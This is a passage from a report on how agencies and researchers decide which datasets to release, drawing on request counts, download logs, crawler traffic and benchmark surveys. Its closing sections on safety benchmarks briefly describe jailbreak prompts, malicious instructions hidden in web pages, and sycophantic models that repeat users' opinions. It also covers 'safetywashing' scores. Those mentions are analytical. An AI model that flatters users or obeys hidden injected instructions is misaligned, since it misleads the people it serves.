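The pandemic also changed which data came first. In 2020 the budget office told agencies to put data for the COVID-19 response ahead of all their other data, and several deadlines moved back. This instruction took priority over requests for data such as crop images or highway records, no matter how many people had made them. Even in normal times, the Federal Data Strategy treated user feedback as only one of several grounds for valuing a dataset, alongside the law, the agency's own main questions and the state of the data.

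### Proposals for a permanent channel

In its *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D* (2019), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the budget office's call but asked it to "institutionalize a demand-driven framework". This would give industry, academia and other groups with a stake in AI a permanent way to help officials identify the most valuable federal data and models and decide which to publish or improve first. The think tank regards these resources as potentially very important for advancing AI and argued that such a framework was needed to make the most of them.

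A permanent channel lets a researcher who discovers a new kind of AI failure request records of it right away, instead of waiting for the next 30-day call. The Center wanted outsiders to help set priorities, but officials could still disagree with them. Memorandum M-25-05 from the Office of Management and Budget now requires each agency to have a process for public requests, which is fairly close to this idea.

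How much the channel would tilt releases depends on who uses it and what officials mean by "highest-value". It would probably attract developers first, because the Center's stated aim was the advancement of AI, though auditors and safety researchers also have a stake in AI and could file requests. Officials could correct for this by judging value to the public as a whole, but then they would no longer simply be following demand.

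The Department of Health and Human Services built its own channel for requests, called Demand-Driven Open Data. According to the Digital.gov article *Demand-Driven Open Data at Health and Human Services*, staff turned each request into a "use case" that described who would use the data, how, and the expected benefit of releasing it. The department published the use cases so that other people could check whether one already covered their needs.

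Suppose a group of hospitals asks for reports of wrong readings by AI diagnostic software. A simple count would treat this as one request. If the hospitals submitted it as a use case, they would explain that they could compare error rates between products and that fewer patients would be misdiagnosed. An official could then consider those patients even though none of them had made a request.

Requests are hard to judge because the people who want the data also describe its value. A company that wants scans to train a product can also promise fewer wrong diagnoses, and an official may struggle to compare the two promises. Publishing the use cases also makes demand hard to measure. If nine other hospitals see that the first group has already asked, they may not bother to file, so one use case could represent one user or hundreds.

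The Digital.gov article explains the design and the department's plans, which included fuller descriptions of each dataset and the links between datasets. It gives no figures for requests received or met. The programme is therefore a useful example of how to ask better questions, but it doesn't provide evidence on whether better questions lead to different releases.

### Toronto's 875 requests

Toronto's open data team lacked the staff to approach all 44 city divisions, so in 2019 it decided to concentrate on data related to five civic issues. Toronto Open Data's *Powering open data with civic issues*, an interview with the team's communications lead, Reham Youssef, explains how the issues were chosen. The mayor had just announced directives on affordable housing, mobility and fiscal responsibility, and the team added climate change and poverty reduction. The team asked residents what data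 they wanted only after it had chosen the five issues.

The first questionnaire failed because it had too many questions and asked for details down to the individual columns of a dataset. Youssef found that people knew they wanted to do something about housing but didn't always know what data they would need. After a month, the team replaced the questionnaire with three simple questions and collected 875 requests.

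To rank requests, the team had designed a scoring system, which Toronto Open Data's *Analyzing results from the civic issues campaign survey* sets out in full:

| What the team scored | Weights |
|---|---|
| Civic issue | 1 for each of the five issues |
| Who asked | City council 1; decision support 0.85; public 0.75; other 0.25 |
| Planned use | City 0.75; app development 0.69; education 0.61; media 0.59; research 0.59; personal 0.37 |
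| Source | In a source system such as a database 1; otherwise 0.25 |

The table does not include how many people asked for a dataset. The team grouped similar requests to see what was popular, but fifty people asking for the same thing would not raise its score. The system combines the three ways of choosing described earlier. The civic issues are a mandate, the source score favors data that is easy to release, and the system considers demand through who is asking and what they plan to do.

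Most of the scoring was unusable for the 875 requests because the team classified everyone who replied as a member of the public, gave each request a single civic issue, and did not yet know how the divisions stored the data. Only the planned use distinguished one request from another. On that measure, someone who wanted to build an app scored 0.69, while a researcher or reporter who wanted the same data scored 0.59.

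The gap is small, but it could matter for AI audits because researchers and reporters carry out many of them. Storage could matter more, because a dataset in a database gets four times the source score of one in a standalone spreadsheet, and incident reports often start out as standalone files. Both effects could occur even if nobody at the city prefers apps to AI audits.

The team asked residents for data requests on five themes and received 256 about climate change, 225 about affordable housing, 154 about poverty, 146 about mobility and 94 about fiscal responsibility. The most common specific topic was pollution, with 64 requests. None of the most common topics concerned AI or automated decisions, but this is weak evidence that residents didn't care about them, because the team hadn't asked about them. Someone worried about a program that ranks applicants for social housing would have had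 to think of raising it under "affordable housing".

The team also labelled 131 of the 875, about 15%, as not applicable. Some were too vague ("water data"), some asked for policies or procedures, and some were complaints. Many other people asked for data the city had already published, such as income by neighbourhood. They needed a better search function rather than a new release. The team had not yet worked out the final rankings when it published its analysis, so the campaign is evidence about what people wanted and how officials planned to choose, not about what the city released.

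### How the counting method changes the ranking

Toronto used its own judgement to rank requests, but even a plain count involves choices. In 2018 the Sunlight Foundation, an American group that campaigned for open government, studied requests made under public-records laws. Its paper, *What information do citizens want?*, used 110,063 requests from 33 cities. An algorithm sorted the text into 60 topics, which researchers then matched to 19 types of data that a city could provide.

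Accident reports for insurance claims were the most popular topic under several of the methods the researchers tried. This result came entirely from cities in Washington State. When the researchers used a measure that reduced the influence of individual cities, accident reports fell to 34th place.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one city receives 1,000 requests, of which 600 are for accident reports and 20 for building permits. Nine other cities receive 100 requests each, with 5 for accident reports and 20 for permits. Adding everything up gives 645 requests for accident reports and 200 for permits, so accident reports come first by a wide margin. If each city counts equally, accident reports make up an average of 10.5% of a city's requests and permits 18.2%, and the order reverses. (The Sunlight Foundation's damping formula may differ from this simple average.)

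Both rankings are correct, but a state office that handles every request itself should use the total, while someone advising a typical city should use the average. The counting method also matters for the 2019 replies. One in four organisations wanted health data, but a count by dataset is dominated by Intel's request for 3,477 health datasets, just as Washington State dominates the total here.

A topic's popularity can also be a misleading guide to what people want to know. Most of the accident reports requested seem to have been ones that drivers or insurers needed for a particular claim. An official who took them for monitoring data and read the high count as demand for road-safety research would be wrong. The Sunlight Foundation likewise found that people asked for individual police reports far more often than for crime statistics, although both would fall under "crime data". A count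 of requests for "AI data" could similarly combine requests for training images with requests for records of AI failures.

### Needs that don't show up as requests

Records of requests show who asked for data and what they asked for. They are a weaker measure of what people need, partly because people stop requesting data once it is published. Budget data is popular when cities publish it, but it hardly appeared among the public-records requests, perhaps because cities routinely publish budgets anyway. If an agency began publishing all its crash reports on driverless cars, requests for them would drop, and an official looking only at requests might conclude that interest had faded.

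Other demand appears only after the data is released. Transport was the second most visited category of open data, yet few people had filed requests for it. Once cities began publishing timetables in a standard format, developers built a community around them. Demand for AI incident records could develop the same way, since researchers may not think of a use for the records until they see what they contain. *Building the National Data Ecosystem America Deserves*, by USAFacts and the Center for Open Data Enterprise, suggests tracking how people use federal data to set priorities. That would count the timetable users but miss anyone who needs data that was never released.

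The effect on AI is harder to establish, because none of these programmes tracked a request through to a finished AI system. Even if an agency had released every dataset on Intel's list and diagnostic AI had then improved, someone would still have to find out whether developers had used the data and whether hospitals' own records would have worked just as well.

The Sunlight Foundation's *Specify methods of determining the prioritization of data release* advises governments to consult the public but not to rely on public participation alone, because doing so can reinforce the preferences "of people already comfortable engaging government". It says officials should also consider whether data helps the public oversee areas prone to ethics violations, or shows how laws and rules are made. They should consider cost too, but not let it outweigh the other factors.

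The foundation was writing about government in general, but its advice also applies to AI systems that governments run. If an agency uses an AI system to decide which benefit claims to investigate, data on those decisions would deserve priority because it lets people check how the agency uses its power.

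## What downloads and reuse show about demand

Many more people download data that is already online than write to an agency to ask for data. Websites record downloads automatically, so an agency that wants to follow demand will probably start with its download counts, which federal agencies already have to publish. These counts rarely show who the users are or why they want the data, and it is increasingly unclear how many of them are people rather than automated programs.

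### A month on data.gov

In October 2026, visitors to data.gov viewed 2,207,910 pages, according to the site's *Sitewide Metrics* (2026). The most popular file was Washington State's data on electric vehicle registrations, with 1,901 downloads. An Environmental Protection Agency table of greenhouse gas emissions by industry came second with 1,585, and New York's winning Powerball numbers since 2010 came third with 1,419. Crime reports from Los Angeles and data on warehouse and retail sales from Montgomery County, Maryland, were also among the most popular files.

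None of these files is safety-relevant data, and none is obviously valuable to AI developers. An agency that followed this list would keep auditors waiting, as the theory predicts, but releasing files such as lottery results would probably do little to speed up commercial AI. The list is also of limited use to federal officials, because only one of the five files comes from a federal agency.

The counts are small enough that the treatment of duplicate entries can change the ranking. Four of the five files are listed twice under the same web address. If the two entries record separate downloads, the Powerball numbers have 2,282 downloads and move ahead of the emissions table, which has 2,220.

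The data.gov team built these reports in 2024 to learn whether people were finding the data they wanted. The reports cover page views, clicks on files, and clicks on links to agency websites (*Data.gov launches metrics tools*, 2024). Most of the data is on the agency websites, so the reports miss anyone who goes straight to the Census Bureau's site, for example, and any program that fetches data directly from an agency. A developer who wants thousands of files at once has good reason to skip the catalogue.

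Even a complete count of downloads would be a poor measure of a dataset's importance. A research group can download the Protein Data Bank once and train a model that thousands of laboratories use, while a student might download lottery numbers ten times for a programming exercise.

### Four times as many users

The October figures look stranger next to the February 2025 figures in *Sitewide Metrics* (2025). The site reports users by device type, and adding these gives a monthly total.

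| | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 1,680,507 | 2,207,910 |
| Users | 442,950 | 1,831,911 |
| Page views per user | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Users on mobile phones | 70,024 (15.8%) | 28,396 (1.6%) |

Page views rose 31%, while the number of users more than quadrupled. A typical user went from viewing about four pages to viewing one. The number of phone users fell by more than half, while the number of desktop users nearly quintupled.

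Automated traffic would explain all of this. Crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, often identify themselves as desktop browsers. If a crawler keeps no record of earlier visits, a website may count it as a new user each time it opens a page. This explanation is an inference from the totals, since the published tables do not separate people from programs.

If phones made up the same 15.8% of human users in February and October, and no crawler was counted as a phone user, then October's 28,396 phone users would imply about 180,000 people in all. Roughly nine in ten of that month's users would be software. This is a rough estimate, and the true share could be quite different. The February figures may already include many crawlers, and some people who used to search on their phones may now ask a chatbot instead. Data.gov was also testing a new catalogue in October, which could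 have changed how the site counts visits.

Government sites also appear to receive heavy automated traffic. Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (2026) reported in February that visits from Lanzhou, China, and Singapore had made up a fifth of traffic to US government websites over three months. Experts did not know who was behind the visits, but some site owners feared that companies were harvesting material to train AI models.

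The catalogue also grew, which gave crawlers more pages to open. *It's already been a big month for Data.gov* (Marcum, 2026) reports an increase from 376,504 entries to 433,944 in the first two weeks of January. More than 33,000 of the new entries were map files from the Census Bureau. A crawler that opened each of these once would produce over 33,000 page views, about 17 times the October download count of the top file. An official who ranked topics by page views might mistake this traffic for a sudden rise in public interest in maps.

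### When software does the asking

*The Fed's 35-year open data bet* (Hart, 2026) reports that half of the users of FRED, the economic database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has run since 1991, are now computers. Their share of requests could be much higher or much lower, since one program may send thousands a day and another only one.

To make things easier for these users, the bank released a connector on October 4 that lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT work with FRED directly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026), an assistant can search for data, read the notes on how statisticians produced it, retrieve figures for chosen dates, create download links and draw graphs. Days before the release, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller said the new protocol would ensure that AI agents interpret and cite the Fed's data accurately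 (Campbell, *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots*, 2026).

If someone asks an assistant how unemployment has changed since January, the assistant might search FRED, pick the headline series and answer in plain language. FRED's log would then show a request for a series the person may never have heard of. The request reflects a real person's demand for an answer, but the assistant chose the dataset. If assistants usually pick the best-known series, those series will look increasingly popular, even when a less familiar one would have answered the question better.

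This could also help people who rarely request the data they need. If a screening program wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant might ask a chatbot whether other people had the same problem, and the chatbot could then look for complaint records.

A crawler is different because it usually takes everything it can reach. Its visits may reflect real demand from an AI developer, but they don't help an official decide which dataset to prepare first. If a crawler opens every page ten times, the camera images and the crash reports each gain ten views. As crawlers make up more of the traffic, a topic's total page views increasingly reflect how many pages the agency has published on it.

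The staff of the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a United Nations site for data on crises, have tried to tell these visitors apart. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026), page views in 2025 were four times those in 2024, even after the team filtered out suspicious traffic. Server load sometimes jumped to 20 or 30 times its normal level. The team believes AI companies value the site because well-organised data is good training material.

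HDX sorts its automated traffic into three groups: bots it wants, such as search engines and AI tools that identify themselves; bots it doesn't want; and a "grey zone" of visitors with no sign of their purpose. An agency could use the same approach to count AI training and retrieval separately for crawlers that accurately identify their purpose, but it would still have trouble classifying traffic in the grey zone.

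The Centre for Humanitarian Data has concluded that counts of visitors and monthly users are "no longer sufficient". It is experimenting with tracking groups of users by what they do, such as those who search and then download something. This should exclude a crawler that follows every link, but not an AI assistant that searches and downloads through a connector like FRED's. An agency might reasonably want to count the assistant, though.

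### Ranking city data by popularity

The Sunlight Foundation's *Who's at the popular table?* (2017) used website logs to score about 21,000 datasets from 141 city and state governments by views and downloads. Police and crime data came first, followed by transport, emergency calls, and housing and economic development. The foundation hoped the ranking would help governments decide what to release first, though it also told them to consult residents.

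The researchers used an algorithm to sort the datasets into 52 topics. They then had to stop New York and Los Angeles from dominating the result, so they added up the views and downloads for each topic within a city, took the natural logarithm of that number, and summed the logarithms across all the cities:

score = ln(uses in city 1) + ln(uses in city 2) + ...

Summing the logarithm of each city's use reduces the influence of large cities, but it also strongly favours topics that many cities already publish. Suppose one city publishes the decisions of an AI system that selects buildings for inspection, and people use the data a million times. The topic scores ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If a hundred cities publish dog licences, and people use each city's data only a hundred times, that topic scores 100 × ln(100), or about 461, which is 33 times as high with a hundredth of the total use.

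Quarati and Nikiforova (2024), in *Automating the Identification of High-Value Datasets in Open Government Data Portals*, wanted to replace much of the manual work of choosing high-value data. They collected download counts in May 2024 from the open data sites of nine American cities, which together listed about 17,000 datasets. They then gave each category in a city a score:

index = (median downloads × share of datasets) + (95th percentile of downloads × share of datasets × 0.05)

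The median is the number of downloads for a typical dataset in the category. The 95th percentile is the number of downloads that only the most popular 5% of its datasets exceed, and it was included to give a category credit for having some very popular datasets. The share is the category's portion of everything the city publishes.

In an invented city, education makes up 30% of the datasets, with a median of 500 downloads and a 95th percentile of 5,000. Education's index is 150 + 75 = 225. Records of AI systems make up 2%, with a median of 2,000 and a 95th percentile of 20,000, so their index is 40 + 20 = 60. The typical AI record has four times as many downloads as the typical education dataset, but its category scores about a quarter as much because the city has published so few AI records. If the city had published none, the category's share and index would both be zero, however much people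 wanted the data.

Something like this happens in New York. Education accounts for 30% of the city's datasets and only about 10% of downloads, but it comes third on the index. Public safety gets slightly more downloads from 4% of the datasets and scores lower. The city's two leading categories also depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure of downloads in New York | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
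| Total | City government | Transportation |
| Mean per dataset | Public safety | Health |
| Median per dataset | Health | Housing and development |
| Index | City government | Housing and development |

Quarati and Nikiforova say that their method is retrospective, that a download does not guarantee that anyone used the data, and that the popularity of a category cannot show which particular datasets a city should open next. They recommend combining the method with forward-looking ones. They also point out that people may ignore a dataset because it is incomplete or badly documented, so a low count in a valuable category could be a reason to improve the data.

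### A few files with most of the downloads

In several of the nine cities, one file accounts for most of the downloads. A live list of police calls makes up more than 80% of all downloads in Dallas. In Austin, the positions of buses and trains make up about half of downloads, and more than half of the datasets have never been downloaded.

Both files change constantly, so a program that uses them has to download them repeatedly. A program that checks once a minute makes 525,600 downloads a year. Ten such programs would make more than five million, about the Dallas file's total by May 2024. These downloads could therefore come from a few apps, although each app might serve thousands of people.

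Chicago's most downloaded file lists city employees with their job titles and salaries. It had about 14 million downloads, more than half of the city's total and more than five per resident, so software almost certainly made most of them. By the index, Chicago's leading category is freedom-of-information data. People use both kinds of data to check on their government, which counts somewhat against the theory that records useful for oversight will always attract little demand. The theory can still be right about AI, since residents have an obvious interest in how a city spends their taxes and may not know which AI systems it uses.

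### Why popular data stays popular

An agency that improves whichever datasets are downloaded most can create the demand it then measures. Suppose a transport agency's bus timetables get 60 downloads a month and its crash reports get 40, only because the timetables came out a year earlier. Each year the agency improves the more popular dataset, and each improvement raises that dataset's downloads by half. After three years the timetables get about 203 downloads a month and the crash reports still get 40. The timetables' share has risen from 60% to 84%, which an official could easily take as proof that the agency had been improving the right dataset.

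Website design adds to the effect. Data.gov has let visitors sort datasets by recent views, which puts popular ones in front of more people. The Sunlight Foundation warned that the way a site displays its data affects how often people view and download it. USAFacts and the Center for Open Data Enterprise have suggested using AI to set priorities based on records of data use. If half of a database's users are software, such a system would rank the data partly by the traffic of other AI systems.

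An agency could use its search logs to get some idea of which unreleased data people want. Data.gov already reports its top search terms, and in July 2024 visitors searched for "shark" 51 times. If fifty people searched for "driverless car crashes" and left without opening anything, the agency would have a reason to consider releasing reports of those crashes. Search logs only show demand from people who think to search the site and know roughly what to type.

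The cycle in the bus example depends on improvements leading to more downloads. Research archives provide better evidence on this than government portals, because some have kept detailed records of how their staff prepare data.

### Curation and reuse in research archives

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) is a large archive of social science data hosted by the University of Michigan. Its staff curate many of the datasets that researchers send in by checking them, converting their formats and writing documentation. Using the archive's download logs, Hemphill et al. (2021) found that people use datasets more when staff have performed many curation tasks on them. Datasets also get more use when they come from institutions or when an outside funder pays for access and preservation.

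This is consistent with curation effort creating demand, but doesn't prove it. An archive has good reason to spend the most time on data it expects to be popular, and institutions often produce large surveys that would attract users anyway. To test whether curation itself increases demand, an archive could randomly choose half of a group of similar datasets for extra curation and compare downloads a few years later.

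If curation increases use, the low demand for some safety-relevant data is partly a result of how agencies have treated it. Crash reports released as scanned forms with unexplained codes will have few users. If an agency took this to mean that nobody wanted them, it would leave them as they were, and use would stay low.

ICPSR's records also show how often people reuse old data. *A dataset for measuring the impact of research data and their curation* (Hemphill, Thomer and colleagues, 2024) links 10,605 ICPSR studies to 94,755 publications. About 76% of the studies had at least one related publication, but most had fewer than 500 users. The publications go back decades, so a recent dataset is unlikely to have as many.

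The 76% is only an approximate rate of reuse. ICPSR's librarians include publications that discuss how researchers collected the data, and some by the original researchers, who may have written them before the archive had the data. Including these can raise the rate. The librarians also miss papers that don't cite the data clearly, which can lower it. A company that trained a model on a survey would probably not appear unless it published a paper about the work.

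Surveys and interviews with researchers are less encouraging. *Use and users of a social science research data archive* (2020) summarizes this earlier work as finding that reuse is "not very extensive". The two results are compatible, because most datasets in an archive can eventually have a user even if most researchers seldom reuse data. For safety-relevant data, a few users may be enough, since one good audit of a program that decides who gets bail could affect thousands of defendants.

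*Re-use of research data in the social sciences* (2024) examines download logs from a Swiss social science archive, where the most downloaded datasets tend to have many versions and frequent updates. Some users return for each new version, which raises the count without adding a new user. The live feeds in Dallas and Austin have a similar problem, though removing duplicates made little difference at the Swiss archive. The archive also asked people why they wanted the data but left "studying" off the list of purposes. An agency could make the same mistake by listing "AI development" but not "checking an AI system".

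### Downloads on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models and datasets, comes closer to recording their demand for data than any government portal. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that only 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 had any documentation, but that these received 95.0% of all downloads. On average, a documented dataset was downloaded about 42 times as often as an undocumented one.

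That average mostly reflects a few very popular datasets, since 82 datasets, about 0.3% of the total, accounted for 80% of downloads. As at ICPSR, the influence could run both ways, because a dataset is easier to use if someone has explained it, and the owners of a popular dataset have more reason to explain it.

Yang and colleagues also measured what the owners wrote about. In the 100 most downloaded datasets, descriptions of content and structure made up about 70% of the documentation, while the section on biases, limitations and effects on society made up 2.1%. An auditor trying to find out why a model treats one group of people worse than another would particularly want that section. Datasets evidently became popular with very little of this information, so a repository that judged documentation by downloads would have no reason to ask for more.

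These figures are now old. By December 1, 2025, the site had 570,802 datasets, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly 24 times as many as in March 2023. The number doubled about every 31 weeks, compared with every 18 weeks in Yang and colleagues' measurement. The share of downloads that goes to documented datasets may also have changed a good deal in the meantime.

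Wilson and colleagues gathered each dataset's region, language, task and type of content, such as text or images, but these labels aren't enough to show what share of downloads goes to safety-relevant data. Most of the labels come from the people who uploaded the data, and many are missing. Even complete labels wouldn't be enough, because a collection of flawed programs could have the same task label whether its owner meant it for testing AI systems or for training them. A small team could read the descriptions of the most downloaded 1%, which is 5,543 datasets, and classify them by hand. This would give a first estimate of how demand divides between building AI systems and checking them.

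The team would still have to be careful with download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, uses the company's internal records with repeated downloads removed, because the public figures are less precise. Dataset counts may have a similar problem. A developer whose software downloads a test set every night would look like 365 users a year, which could make evaluation data seem more popular than it is.

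Some of the data used to train AI models is never downloaded. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and AI systems had generated around 40% of them, according to Wilson and colleagues. If developers make more of their own training data, downloads of public training data could fall while AI development speeds up.

It is also hard to trace a download to a finished model. Developers can record on Hugging Face which datasets they used, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined such records for about two million models. The most common entry was "imagefolder", a generic name for loading pictures from a folder. It doesn't identify the pictures, so an agency that had released traffic camera images could not tell from this entry whether anyone had trained a model on them.

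## Which tasks AI researchers build datasets and benchmarks for

A published paper normally names the data behind its results, whereas a download count can't show whether anyone built something with the data. Several teams have counted papers to learn which tasks have datasets and benchmarks (standard tests), and which of these resources other researchers later use.

These counts measure what AI researchers work on more directly than requests or downloads do. They don't indicate whether a dataset made any system better, and they miss work that companies keep private. Because benchmarks are evaluation data, the counts mainly cover that kind of safety-relevant data and seldom include audit records or incident reports.

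### A few datasets in most of the papers

Much of the early evidence comes from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets researchers used and how well their models scored. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks from the site, 2,447 for computer vision and 1,318 for language. Among language datasets that first had results in 2018, the 22% with the most papers had as many papers as the rest combined. For vision datasets, the figure was 21%. When datasets of every age were included, the figures were 10% for language and 5% for vision. Older datasets have had longer to collect papers, which may explain part of the difference.

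Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so researchers seem to have used many of them only once or twice. Some may have been used more often, since Ott and colleagues estimate that the website held only about a third of record-setting results.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to follow 133 tasks from 2015 to 2020. For each task, they measured the concentration of dataset use with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. For example, a task with four datasets would score 0.60 if one had 70 uses and the others 10 each (with the team's correction for small samples). After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose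 by 0.113 over the five years, with a smaller rise or none in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses they could trace.

Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though they had made new ones for their own. In the median task, they had made 62.5% of the distinct datasets specifically for that task, but they used borrowed ones 57.8% of the time. Only about 7% of papers on generating images tested their models on data made for that purpose. Many researchers instead used collections made for recognising objects, such as ImageNet.

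Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, found a similar pattern in 17,495 papers. In each of four fields (language, vision, robotics and machine learning), more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car fitted with cameras and other sensors. Their software counted a dataset only if a paper named it at least twice and cited the article that introduced it. A government table usually has no such article, so the software would not count it no matter how many researchers used it.

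Companies' researchers used public data too. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (Reddi, Diamos and colleagues, 2021) reports that 78.3% of 1,977 papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, published between 2015 and 2020, used open datasets. The share for each company was between 77% and 80%. These figures may overstate how much the companies depended on public data, because researchers have a special reason to use it in papers, where it lets other people check and compare the results. A company could publish a paper using open images and train its product on its own images.

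All of these figures are several years old, but two reviews of smaller fields partly update them. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 204 papers that used open data on how students learn. Of the 172 datasets in those papers, 116 (67.4%) had already appeared elsewhere. *LAND* (2026) reports that about 14 datasets are cited for each new one released in research on neuromorphic computing, which models chips and sensors on the nervous system.

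Researchers still reuse old data heavily, but that reuse can be spread across many datasets. The learning-analytics papers contain 286 uses of 172 datasets, or about 1.7 uses per dataset. Two prize-winning datasets each appeared six times, in about 3% of the papers, and another prize-winner appeared once. These shares are far below KITTI's in robotics, though a review of 204 papers may be too small to support broad conclusions about AI research.

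### Agent benchmarks and real jobs

Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, which carry out tasks in a web browser or other software. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields of work. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two people agreed about 90% of the time.

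Software is heavily over-represented. Most of the benchmarking effort goes to computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Other fields get very little, even where most of the work happens on a computer:

| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Share of the work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

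The shares in the middle column are out of 19,179, so legal work has about 60 examples. The 19,179 total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because one task can match several fields.

AI systems' abilities may be less skewed toward programming than the tests are. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that is good at programming can use that skill in many other fields. For example, an accountant's agent might write a short program to reconcile two ledgers. But a programming test can't measure whether an agent has understood a contract.

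*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on what workers want AI to do. The team used a survey in which more than 1,500 people rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their job. The team kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages, and dropped duties that an agent couldn't do digitally or that the team couldn't evaluate. This left 130 tasks in 35 occupations. In one task, an agent working for a reporter must compare several years of water-quality files with federal guidance and identify the communities at risk.

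In the harder half of the benchmark, 51.7% of the files came from public sources such as federal agencies, city websites and court filings, and the team invented the rest. Someone can therefore still write a test of ordinary office work when a public record is missing, though invented files can't replace records of a real AI system in use.

The JobBench team also ran each task several times with different agents and kept it only if the runs together satisfied more than 90% of the grading rules. This step would remove a duty that no current agent could do, even if workers badly wanted help with it. So even a benchmark that starts from what workers want ends up covering only the tasks that its makers can grade and that existing systems can partly do.

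### How many benchmarks test safety

Three reviews from 2026 count safety benchmarks, but each uses different criteria for what to include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines AI safety as an "endeavor dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems", which includes bias and offensive language as well as misuse. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues tests for language models, from tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counts only tests of whether an agent behaves safely when it can take actions such as sending emails or deleting files. It excludes tests of what a model writes, including BBQ, a well-known test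 of social bias.

| Review | What it counts | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Tests for harms from AI systems | 210 |
| Solanke | Safety tests for language models, 2018–2026 | 195 |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | Safety tests for agents, 2023–2026 | 40 |

We can't convert any of these numbers into a share of all benchmarks. Dividing Yu and colleagues' 210 by the 3,765 in Ott and colleagues' study gives 5.6%, but that older study stops in 2022 and covers only vision and language. To measure how far benchmarks tilt toward certain tasks, someone would have to classify every entry in a single list of benchmarks by the same definition.

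The reviews also report different trends. Solanke finds that new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Li, Fung and colleagues find only two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023 and the fastest growth in 2025. Both could be right if researchers moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Solanke's catalogue might also be missing some recent work.

As with other benchmarks, few safety benchmarks become popular. Solanke puts only 7 of the 195 in the top tier, which is for tests that are clearly a community standard or have many citations. The code repositories of 137 have gone stale, and 165 test only English. An agency might help more by keeping an existing test up to date than by releasing material for a new one.

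Most of the tests are also narrow. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) look only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, while just two look for unforeseen kinds of failure. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 (79%), so a rude reply and instructions for a weapon could count as one failure each. And 186 (89%) use fixed data, which makes contamination more likely. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

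Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks agreed about which models were safer. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Even so, a developer could choose the benchmark on which its own model does best.

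### When a safety score mostly measures general ability

A benchmark can have "safety" in its title and still reward progress that developers would have made anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and combined them into a single capability score. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 70.8%. After adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

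| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fall back on social stereotypes | −37.3% |
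| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of their safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

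A company that trains a larger model and changes nothing else will probably get a higher TruthfulQA score, and it can then advertise the new model as safer. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If an agency released more questions like TruthfulQA's, developers would probably score better on them through work they were already doing. The agency could report that it had released safety-relevant data, but it would have done little to make safety advance sooner relative to other capabilities. Data on sycophancy or weapons knowledge is more promising, because those problems got worse as models became more capable.

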